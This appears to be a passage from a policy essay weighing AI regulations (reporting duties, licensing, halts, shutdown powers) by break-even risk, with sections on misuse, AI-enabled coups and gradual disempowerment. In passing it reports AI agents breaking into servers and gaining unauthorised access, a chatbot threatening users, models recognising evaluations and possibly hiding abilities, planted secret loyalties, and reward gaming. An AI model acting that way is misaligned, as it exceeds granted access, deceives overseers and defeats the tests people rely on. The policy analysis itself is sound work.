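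In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a hunch does not meet this standard.

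Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 5 percent or 10 percent as a measurement. But a government still has to decide, even if it doesn't name a probability. If it rejects a halt that would break even at a 2.9 percent risk, it is acting as though the risk is lower than that. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, a fairly confident prediction about something they consider too uncertain to forecast.

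A legislator also needs to know only whether the probability of a takeover is above or below a rule's break-even point. The tournament's two medians are both far above 0.03 percent, the break-even point for the reporting duty, so the AI experts and the forecasting specialists could agree on that rule. They would probably also agree on licensing, but they would disagree on the halt, which breaks even at about the experts' median. The unreliability of the numbers is therefore a much stronger objection to burdensome rules than to light ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and choose policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

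Another reader raised a problem with using forecasts for p. The formula needs the probability of catastrophe *without* the rule, but forecasters usually take into account what people are likely to do about the danger. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everybody was sure that a space mission would deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Carlsmith lists regulation among the reasons his fourth premise might turn out false, so his total already assumes some of the response that legislators are considering and may understate the risk of doing nothing.

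### Separating ignorance from chance

A single probability can also hide how little evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six sides must have a star. If somebody insists on a single probability of rolling a star, you might say one in three, based on the sides you have seen.

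In Lohn's terms, your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, the strength of the evidence for it. Its Plausibility is 4/6, or 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. An expert who gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe might have a great deal of evidence, a quarter of it for catastrophe and the rest against. Or the expert might have almost none, with 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against, and ignorance making up the rest. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as asking for a probability.

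Belief and Plausibility are useful for describing the dispute over the strong thesis because its defenders have offered little direct evidence for it. Thorstad, Gallow and Sharadin have found gaps in the arguments for the thesis without showing that it is false, so their criticism lowers Belief much more than it lowers Plausibility. A legislator could reasonably want a high enough Belief before supporting a $20 trillion halt, but accept Plausibility alone for a cheap rule that would be easy to repeal.

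### When the loss is almost infinite

Any rule that reduces the risk at all can pass the test if L is large enough. Some people count everyone who might ever have been born as part of the loss. If this makes L a million times larger, the halt breaks even at a probability of about 3 in 100 million, which nobody could distinguish from zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God however unlikely he is to exist, because the penalty for wrongly doubting him is infinite.

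A rule could also raise the chance of the same huge loss. For example, a halt in one country might slightly raise the chance that a more reckless country builds superintelligence first, and that chance must also be multiplied by L. When L is large enough, ordinary costs stop mattering, and whether the rule is good depends only on whether it lowers the total risk. People who disagree about a halt usually disagree about whether it would lower that risk, so a huge L doesn't settle their argument.

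In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should leave these enormous numbers out of their calculations. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. One common argument for it implies that we should reduce existential risk even if that demands extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and they don't think a democratic government can base its policy on that. They argue that it doesn't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

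Jones reaches a similar conclusion for AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per head. If that risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP every year, depending on how effective the spending was. In his fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

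Jones's calculation shows that we don't need an astronomical L to take the problem seriously. But it doesn't resolve Thorstad's objection, because Jones relies on experts' beliefs about the size of the risk, and Thorstad doubts that their arguments support those beliefs. If the risk of death is 0.01 percent rather than 1 percent, avoiding it is worth $1,000 to each person. Jones also estimates how much to spend on making AI safer, not the cost of going without AI.

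### What restrictions cost

A halt would do harm mainly by preventing or delaying good things AI might have done. For example, it could delay cures for diseases until after some of the people who needed them had died. Jones had earlier modeled how much existential risk would be worth accepting in exchange for very fast economic growth. *‘The AI Dilemma’* summarizes that model, extends it to include growth from sources other than advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risk. A halt would do less harm if people could get many of the same benefits from existing AI or ordinary research.

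Enforcement has its own dangers. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports serious efforts to slow down when safety requires it, but worries that many international schemes would concentrate power and bring AI development under central control. If a single authority controls the chips and decides who may do research, its leaders could become very hard to remove. Most people could then have less say in humanity's future, even though the rule was meant to keep that future under human control. Carlsmith also worries that a badly designed slowdown could let authoritarian governments get ahead. Progress could also build up during a pause and then arrive faster than society could adapt.

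These side effects can change r as well as C. Carlsmith gives the example of two rival countries, one of them yours. The risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and eventually 10 percent if neither rushes.

Suppose your rival will rush whatever you do. Holding back then raises the risk from 50 to 60 percent, so r is minus 20 percent, and a larger L makes the rule worse. But if your rival also holds back, your restraint lowers the risk from 50 to 10 percent, and r is 80 percent. The same domestic halt could raise or lower the risk, depending on what another government does. This gives some support to critics of Sanders and Casar's bill who want an international agreement before any mandatory pause.

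In Carlsmith's example, neither country gains by breaking a mutual slowdown if it cares enough about the extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk, although many people assume that each would want to rush whatever the other did. But a government may not believe in the risk, or may assume that its rival will cheat. Carlsmith is most confident about the case for "building the brakes", which means giving governments the ability to slow AI development if they get stronger evidence that they need to. They could build this ability now without having decided to use it.

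### Acting before the evidence arrives

Because a legislature can lift a halt but no one can undo permanent disempowerment, legislators have a reason to preserve their ability to act later, even when a halt would do more harm than good today.

We can put a rough value on that ability. Suppose there is one chance in four that the world is dangerous, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and three chances in four that it is safer, with a 0.1 percent risk. The average risk is about 2.6 percent, just below the break-even point for the halt, so a legislature that had to decide now should vote against the halt.

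But suppose reports from developers could show, in time to act, which world we live in. In the dangerous world, the halt would be worth $68 trillion (10 percent of a fifth of $3,400 trillion) and cost $20 trillion, for a net gain of $48 trillion. The chance that we are in that world is one in four, so the information is worth $12 trillion on average. Even if the reports had only a 1 percent chance of settling the question, they would be worth $120 billion, compared with the reporting duty's cost of $1 billion.

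This example also helps with an objection to using averages at all. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe due to out-of-control AI, but argues that averages are misleading when the underlying probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The average would be the right number to put in the formula if we had to choose once and for all. When we can wait and learn more, it is misleading because it leaves out the value of finding out whether the risk is high or low.

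Casper and colleagues make a similar case in legal terms. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do their work. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

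They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and documentation of how a developer would shut down its systems. Companies won't necessarily volunteer this information. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, in case the documents turn up in court.

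California's experience fits the distinction fairly well. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that policy "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Its successor, SB 53, which he signed a year later, will provide some of that evidence.

Casper and colleagues suspect that calls for more evidence are often a way to delay regulation, as they were in debates over tobacco and climate change. That is a reason to look carefully at who is making the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and Thorstad gives detailed reasons for his doubts. The best reply Casper and colleagues have to him is that how much evidence exists depends partly on the law, so legislators who wait for strong evidence before requiring anyone to collect it may wait a very long time.

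The precautionary principle is a more general version of the same reply. Roughly, it is the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for failing to guard against it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the principle is useless in its strongest form, because precautions also carry risks, so it forbids them along with everything else. He favors a narrower version for catastrophes, which still takes account of the precautions' downsides. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), but requires it to be applied consistently, so that the standard of evidence that justifies a precaution doesn't also rule it out.

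A worldwide halt has trouble meeting Steel's requirement. If a plausible scenario of AI takeover is enough to justify the halt, then a plausible scenario in which a government uses the halt to seize permanent control is enough to forbid it. Supporters must then show that AI takeover is the greater or more likely danger, which requires the kind of comparison they may have hoped to avoid by appealing to precaution. A duty to report incidents meets the requirement much more easily, because it is hard to think of a plausible way for incident reports to cause a catastrophe.

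### Who has to prove what

Often nobody will be able to show whether the risk is above or below the break-even point. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it falls on people who want restrictions, because high estimates of the risk are being used to justify limits on freedom.

Carlsmith would put much more of the burden of proof on the companies. He thinks a private company that is going to take a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to make a safety case, a detailed argument that its system is safe enough. He wants this to be at least as thorough as the safety cases governments require for nuclear power and commercial flight, and he thinks it should be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards. Axios also compares AI to aviation, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of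 safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

The comparison with aircraft is persuasive about how much risk people would accept, but less so about what a company could prove. Engineers can make a good safety case for a plane because they have accident records and well-tested physics, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has neither. Tests can't replace that evidence if a capable model recognizes that it is being tested. A developer may therefore never be able to prove its superintelligence safe, in which case requiring proof would amount to a ban. But if the regulator has to prove it dangerous instead, that may also be impossible, and the company could then do as it likes.

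Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the court, and the two needn't fall on the same side. There is a good case for making developers produce the evidence, however likely or unlikely a catastrophe is. They have the models, the training records and the logs, and can provide these far more easily than anyone else could produce evidence without them. Hawley's bill would do this by requiring developers to hand over material for testing.

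The burden of persuasion is harder to assign, and it should depend partly on what happens if the decision is wrong. For a single system that could do great and irreversible harm, it seems fair to make the developer persuade the regulator, because wrongly refusing would only delay one product. Sanders and Casar's bill does this by requiring approval before release. For a halt to all advanced AI work, a wrong decision in either direction could be extremely harmful, and the government would be restricting many people who have done nothing dangerous. Thorstad's demand for a strong argument is reasonable here, and supporters of a halt should have to meet it.

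## Which rules are justified even if AI systems do not seek power

Supporters of a halt could try to meet that demand without making any claim about whether AI systems will seek power. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), warned that humans might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They also warned about terrorism, automated warfare and mass manipulation, which require only people with bad intentions and powerful tools. A legislator who was certain the strong thesis was false would still have to decide what to do about these misuses.

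Such a legislator could still accept weaker claims about power-seeking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gained access that nobody had given them, and agents like that are a problem even if no AI system would ever try to disempower humanity.

### Misuse

AI can make misuse worse by giving skills to people who already want to do harm. Somebody who wants to start an epidemic may not know how to grow a pathogen, and a capable model could explain the steps and help troubleshoot.

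Developers train models to refuse such requests, but a model often can't tell what a request is for. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who wants to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password. The attacker asks an AI to look through social media profiles and then to write a persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same two requests, and only the attacker knows that these are part of an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can misuse.

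Their main objection to restricting AI on these grounds is that other defenses work better. Email filters and staff training stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances.

Hacking offers a fairly good precedent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download many of these tools, and they became a core part of defense. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a brief period 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

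Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that biological weapons appear much easier to build than to defend against. A company can often patch a server overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. Misuse is therefore a stronger reason to restrict AI that helps people work with pathogens than AI that helps them hack.

### Accidents by agents with narrow tasks

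An agent can also do great harm while pursuing an ordinary assignment. It might take a destructive shortcut and act too fast for anyone to stop it, or one fault might affect millions of copies at once. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They consider that concentration of control a bigger problem than the accident itself.

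Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch most faults before the stakes get high. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators helped, since Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its license.

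But OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer could reject them. Companies also have less reason to be careful when nobody can trace the harm to their product, as has happened with social media.

People could probably notice and recover from even a very bad accident. Legislators should therefore weigh the cost of these rules against the ordinary losses they would prevent, as they do in aviation, and leave the $3,400 trillion loss out of the break-even formula. The lighter rules can still break even without it.

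### People who use AI to seize power

Anyone who wants to take over a country by force needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and both can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work. A president might replace officials with AI systems that are loyal only to the president. An engineer might hide a secret loyalty in systems that an army later relies on. Or a few people at a leading developer might keep the best models for hacking and strategy to themselves.

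The danger that people will use AI systems to do harm doesn't depend on the claim that those systems will seek power. If anything, it grows as developers get better at making AI obedient, because a perfectly obedient system would not refuse to help them.

The main objection is that a plotter would have to wait until AI could do most of the work of an army and a civil service, and by then rivals would probably have capable AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks when they wrote their first essay. However, they left military AI out of their analysis, and a plotter would most want AI in the army.

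The plotter would also be taking a risk. One participant in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a human coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust it to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. But this risk wouldn't deter a plotter who was convinced by Thorstad.

### Institutions that no longer need people

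In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think people could also lose control "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers get that money by working. About 60 percent of US economic output pays for labor.

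If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply than people, firms that keep employing people will lose business to firms that don't. Workers will then no longer receive most of the income. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments that depend on oil revenue. It will also have less to fear from them if AI runs its police. All this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked, so making individual systems obedient wouldn't solve the problem.

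In the milder version, people stay rich but have less and less say. In the worse version, AI companies and their machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Bengio and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2023, noting that AI "may not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over".

The obvious objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes such scenarios for including the feedback that makes things worse but omitting the feedback that would slow them down. In them, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually behaved. People also react to what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI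 could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also warn that some remedies only move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits to support everyone, for example, citizens depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depends on them.

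Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but an upheaval could also end badly. A strike works only while employers need workers, so the outcome depends largely on whether people organize before they lose that leverage.

### Testing the rules one by one

The table gives rough judgments of how well each of these dangers supports each kind of rule. "Mixed" means that the danger supports the rule in one way and counts against it in another.

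| Rule | Misuse | Accidents | Human power grabs | Gradual disempowerment | Verdict without the strong thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Some | Strong | Some | Weak | Justified |
| Capability testing | Strong | Some | Some | Weak | Justified |
| Security of model weights | Strong | Weak | Mixed | Weak | Justified for dangerous models |
| Means to shut systems down | Some | Strong | Mixed | Weak | Justified, with limits on who can use them |
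| Licensing of developers | Some | Some | Mixed | Weak | Doubtful, except in narrow forms |
| Limits on training scale | Some | Weak | Mixed | Some | Mainly useful for buying time |
| Ban on long-term planning agents | Weak | Some | Weak | Weak | Mostly fails |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Some | Some | Mixed | Some | Needs a different argument |

Incident reporting is almost as well justified if AI systems do not seek power. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the policies that would help whatever the future of AI, along with protection for whistleblowers, who might be the only people to learn that an executive had ordered an AI system to be made secretly loyal to them. Incident reporting does little about gradual disempowerment, because a bank that replaces its last loan officer with AI has no incident to report. Kulveit and colleagues want regular statistics to track this kind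 of change, such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

An official who rejects the strong thesis can trust capability tests a little more, because there is less reason to fear that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, though models' awareness that they are being evaluated remains a problem. Testing before release also gives hospitals and software companies time to prepare for what a new model can do, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan regard such voluntary testing as a fairly modest intervention.

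Security of model weights matters because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. The benefit may not last long, since Kapoor and Narayanan say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Security also keeps a foreign government or a criminal gang from stealing a model, but it can leave a few insiders with exclusive access, which could help them seize power. Outside auditors should therefore be able to see what those insiders are doing.

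The power to shut systems down has a similar problem. It is very useful in an accident, and it lets a developer cut off a criminal's account, though not a copy of the model that the criminal has downloaded. But an official who can shut down any model can also shut down those that opposition parties and journalists use. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a court to review each order within days. The power also becomes harder to use as society comes to depend on AI, because a government would be reluctant to shut down a system that runs hospitals. The rule should therefore require operators to keep a way of managing without the system.

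Licensing is harder to justify if AI systems do not seek power. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. Licensing would do the first two even if Congress passed it in the normal way. They also expect licensing to escalate. To keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it, officials would have to control downloadable models and online access to capable ones, and then do the same for each new technology.

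They compare this with a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Her first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet, while the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Legislators could narrow AI licensing too, for example by requiring a license only to offer a model that gives expert help with pathogens, or to let an AI drive a car. Either requirement would be much easier to justify than a license for advanced AI in general.

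Limits on training scale would slow the arrival of new abilities, giving people time to improve defenses and institutions. But they are a blunt way to prevent misuse. They also might not stop gradual disempowerment, which is driven by how widely firms adopt AI, because firms could keep adopting models that are already legal. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests managing gradual loss of control mostly downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

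### What remains of the two bans

The ban on long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues proposed depends most heavily on claims about power-seeking. Their argument doesn't require intelligent agents in general to seek power, so rejecting that general claim doesn't refute it. But someone who also denies that a capable long-term planner would seize control of its reward has little reason to support the ban except the risk of accidents.

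Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this way of building agents is risky. They say training an agent to maximize a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing misalignment, and mention a boat-racing agent that learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. That seems too optimistic now that agents trained by reinforcement learning have broken into another company's servers. Without banning these agents, a regulator worried about accidents could limit what they can access, or how long they act without a check, as Osogami proposes.

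There is still a case for a permanent ban on superintelligence even if AI systems do not seek power, because whoever commanded a perfectly obedient superintelligence might be able to overpower everyone else. In one respect, this is a better reason for a *permanent* ban than power-seeking is. If the danger is that nobody can control the system, the ban can end when scientists learn how to control it, but that same discovery would increase the danger from whoever is in control.

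Supporters who argue this way would have to show that no arrangement for sharing control could work. They would also have to answer Carlsmith's worry that enforcement concentrates power. Gradual disempowerment is a weaker argument for a ban on superintelligence, because Kulveit and colleagues think incremental improvements in AI could be enough to cause it. A ban might therefore leave the dangerous systems legal. Kulveit and colleagues propose different rules, including human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, since firms would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that adopted them could fall behind.

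### Central control or many hands

Several of the ratings are "mixed" because some risks are a reason to limit who has capable AI and others are a reason to spread it. A government that wants to keep AI away from terrorists will prefer a few companies that it can watch closely, while one that fears a coup, or the slow decline of its citizens' influence, will want many people and institutions to have capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think compromise is likely to resolve this conflict, because a measure that lowers one risk may raise the other.

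Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, compare four broad policies by the risk each leaves of loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship. They rate an internationally coordinated halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium for lock-in. They rate a US national project to build advanced AI first as low risk for misuse but high for the other three. They rate the current light-touch approach as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium for war and lock-in. They rate the fourth policy, in which rival countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage, as high risk for war.

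Even if we ignore loss of control, the halt still has the best ratings, because no other policy does better on any of the remaining risks. Supporters of a halt can use this result, but the ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments and don't account for the benefits a halt would delay. Someone who thinks better defenses can contain misuse would also rate the light-touch approach much more favorably.

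### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts in government, setting up early warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI. Borrowing from safety engineering, they also say that an AI system should have access only to what its task requires, that its important actions should be reversible, and that a circuit breaker should stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. All of these measures would also hinder an AI that did seek power.

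"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. It compares the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. More observations then resolved the uncertainty. The paper doesn't claim that the risk from misalignment is zero, and it favors policies that do no harm if its own assumptions turn out to be wrong.

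Some of their recommendations don't meet that standard, as they acknowledge. Releasing models openly and encouraging competition would spread power, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would do both cautiously for now and be ready to change course, which is difficult with open models because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Resilience also requires governments to do many things well. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it, and they blame the weakness of ordinary American policymaking. It would be unfair to compare a hypothetical, well-funded resilience program with a licensing system run by the same struggling government.

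People can support resilience without agreeing that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology* rejects that premise but allows that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct. If AI is extraordinarily powerful, it is especially important not to slow down defenders while their adversaries carry on.

### Laws that bind the AI systems themselves

In *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, Johnston (2023) proposes extending the law to AI agents. They would have to know the law and try to obey it, and authorities would intervene when an agent broke it. He suggests forbidding AI agents to hack, escape from containment, copy themselves beyond narrow limits, or acquire additional money or computing power. He would also limit how much wealth and power any agent, including people, companies and states, may accumulate. This limit would address human power grabs and gradual disempowerment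 as well.

Johnston argues that an AI trying to turn the world into paperclips would break laws on financial transactions, pollution and personal injury long before it killed everyone, and that the authorities would notice. This works if the AI is weak enough for the authorities to stop. He admits that his approach may require the strongest version of instrumental convergence to be false. If it is true, and machines smarter than humans inevitably develop dangerous values, he thinks that "any alignment framework will be strained". He suspects that it is false, which would make existential risk lower, and that an AI system's values will depend on how people design and train it.

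His list of forbidden acts is still useful to someone who is undecided. An investigator could look for each one in a log, as with the conduct triggers in existing laws. It is unclear what punishing a machine would achieve, so in practice the penalties would have to fall on the company that built or used it.

### Whether the remaining rules are too weak

People who expect catastrophe have a serious objection to choosing rules by whether they would be justified even if AI systems did not seek power. If misaligned superintelligence is the main danger, leaving it out of the argument produces rules designed for smaller dangers. Barnett and Scher consider the light-touch approach "extremely unsafe" and haven't seen a credible account of how it could remain stable.

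*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay by an advocate of an international ban, reaches a similar conclusion after considering the lighter rules one at a time. It argues that a dangerous enough AI could fool safety tests, and that incident reporting depends on luck because the first serious incident might go undetected or come too late.

Even so, the essay supports such rules. Whistleblower protection and published test results make it more likely that the public will hear about an alarming incident in time to demand something stronger. Whether small laws lead to bigger ones is less certain. A 1983 review cited in the essay found mixed results in experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. After passing small laws, politicians might also decide that they had already dealt with AI.

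The objection is right that incident reports and pathogen screening wouldn't stop a superintelligence determined to take over, so stopping one is not a reason to support them. Someone who thinks the strong thesis has a real chance of being true therefore has a reason to want more than these rules.

Barnett and Scher suggest one stronger measure that skeptics might accept. They want governments to build an "Off Switch" that could halt dangerous AI development everywhere, an idea close to Carlsmith's "brakes". They argue that it would also help against terrorism and international instability, so people who doubt that AI will turn against us still have reasons to build it. Those who worry more about people seizing power would want to know who could use the switch, and would probably insist that no single government could use it alone.
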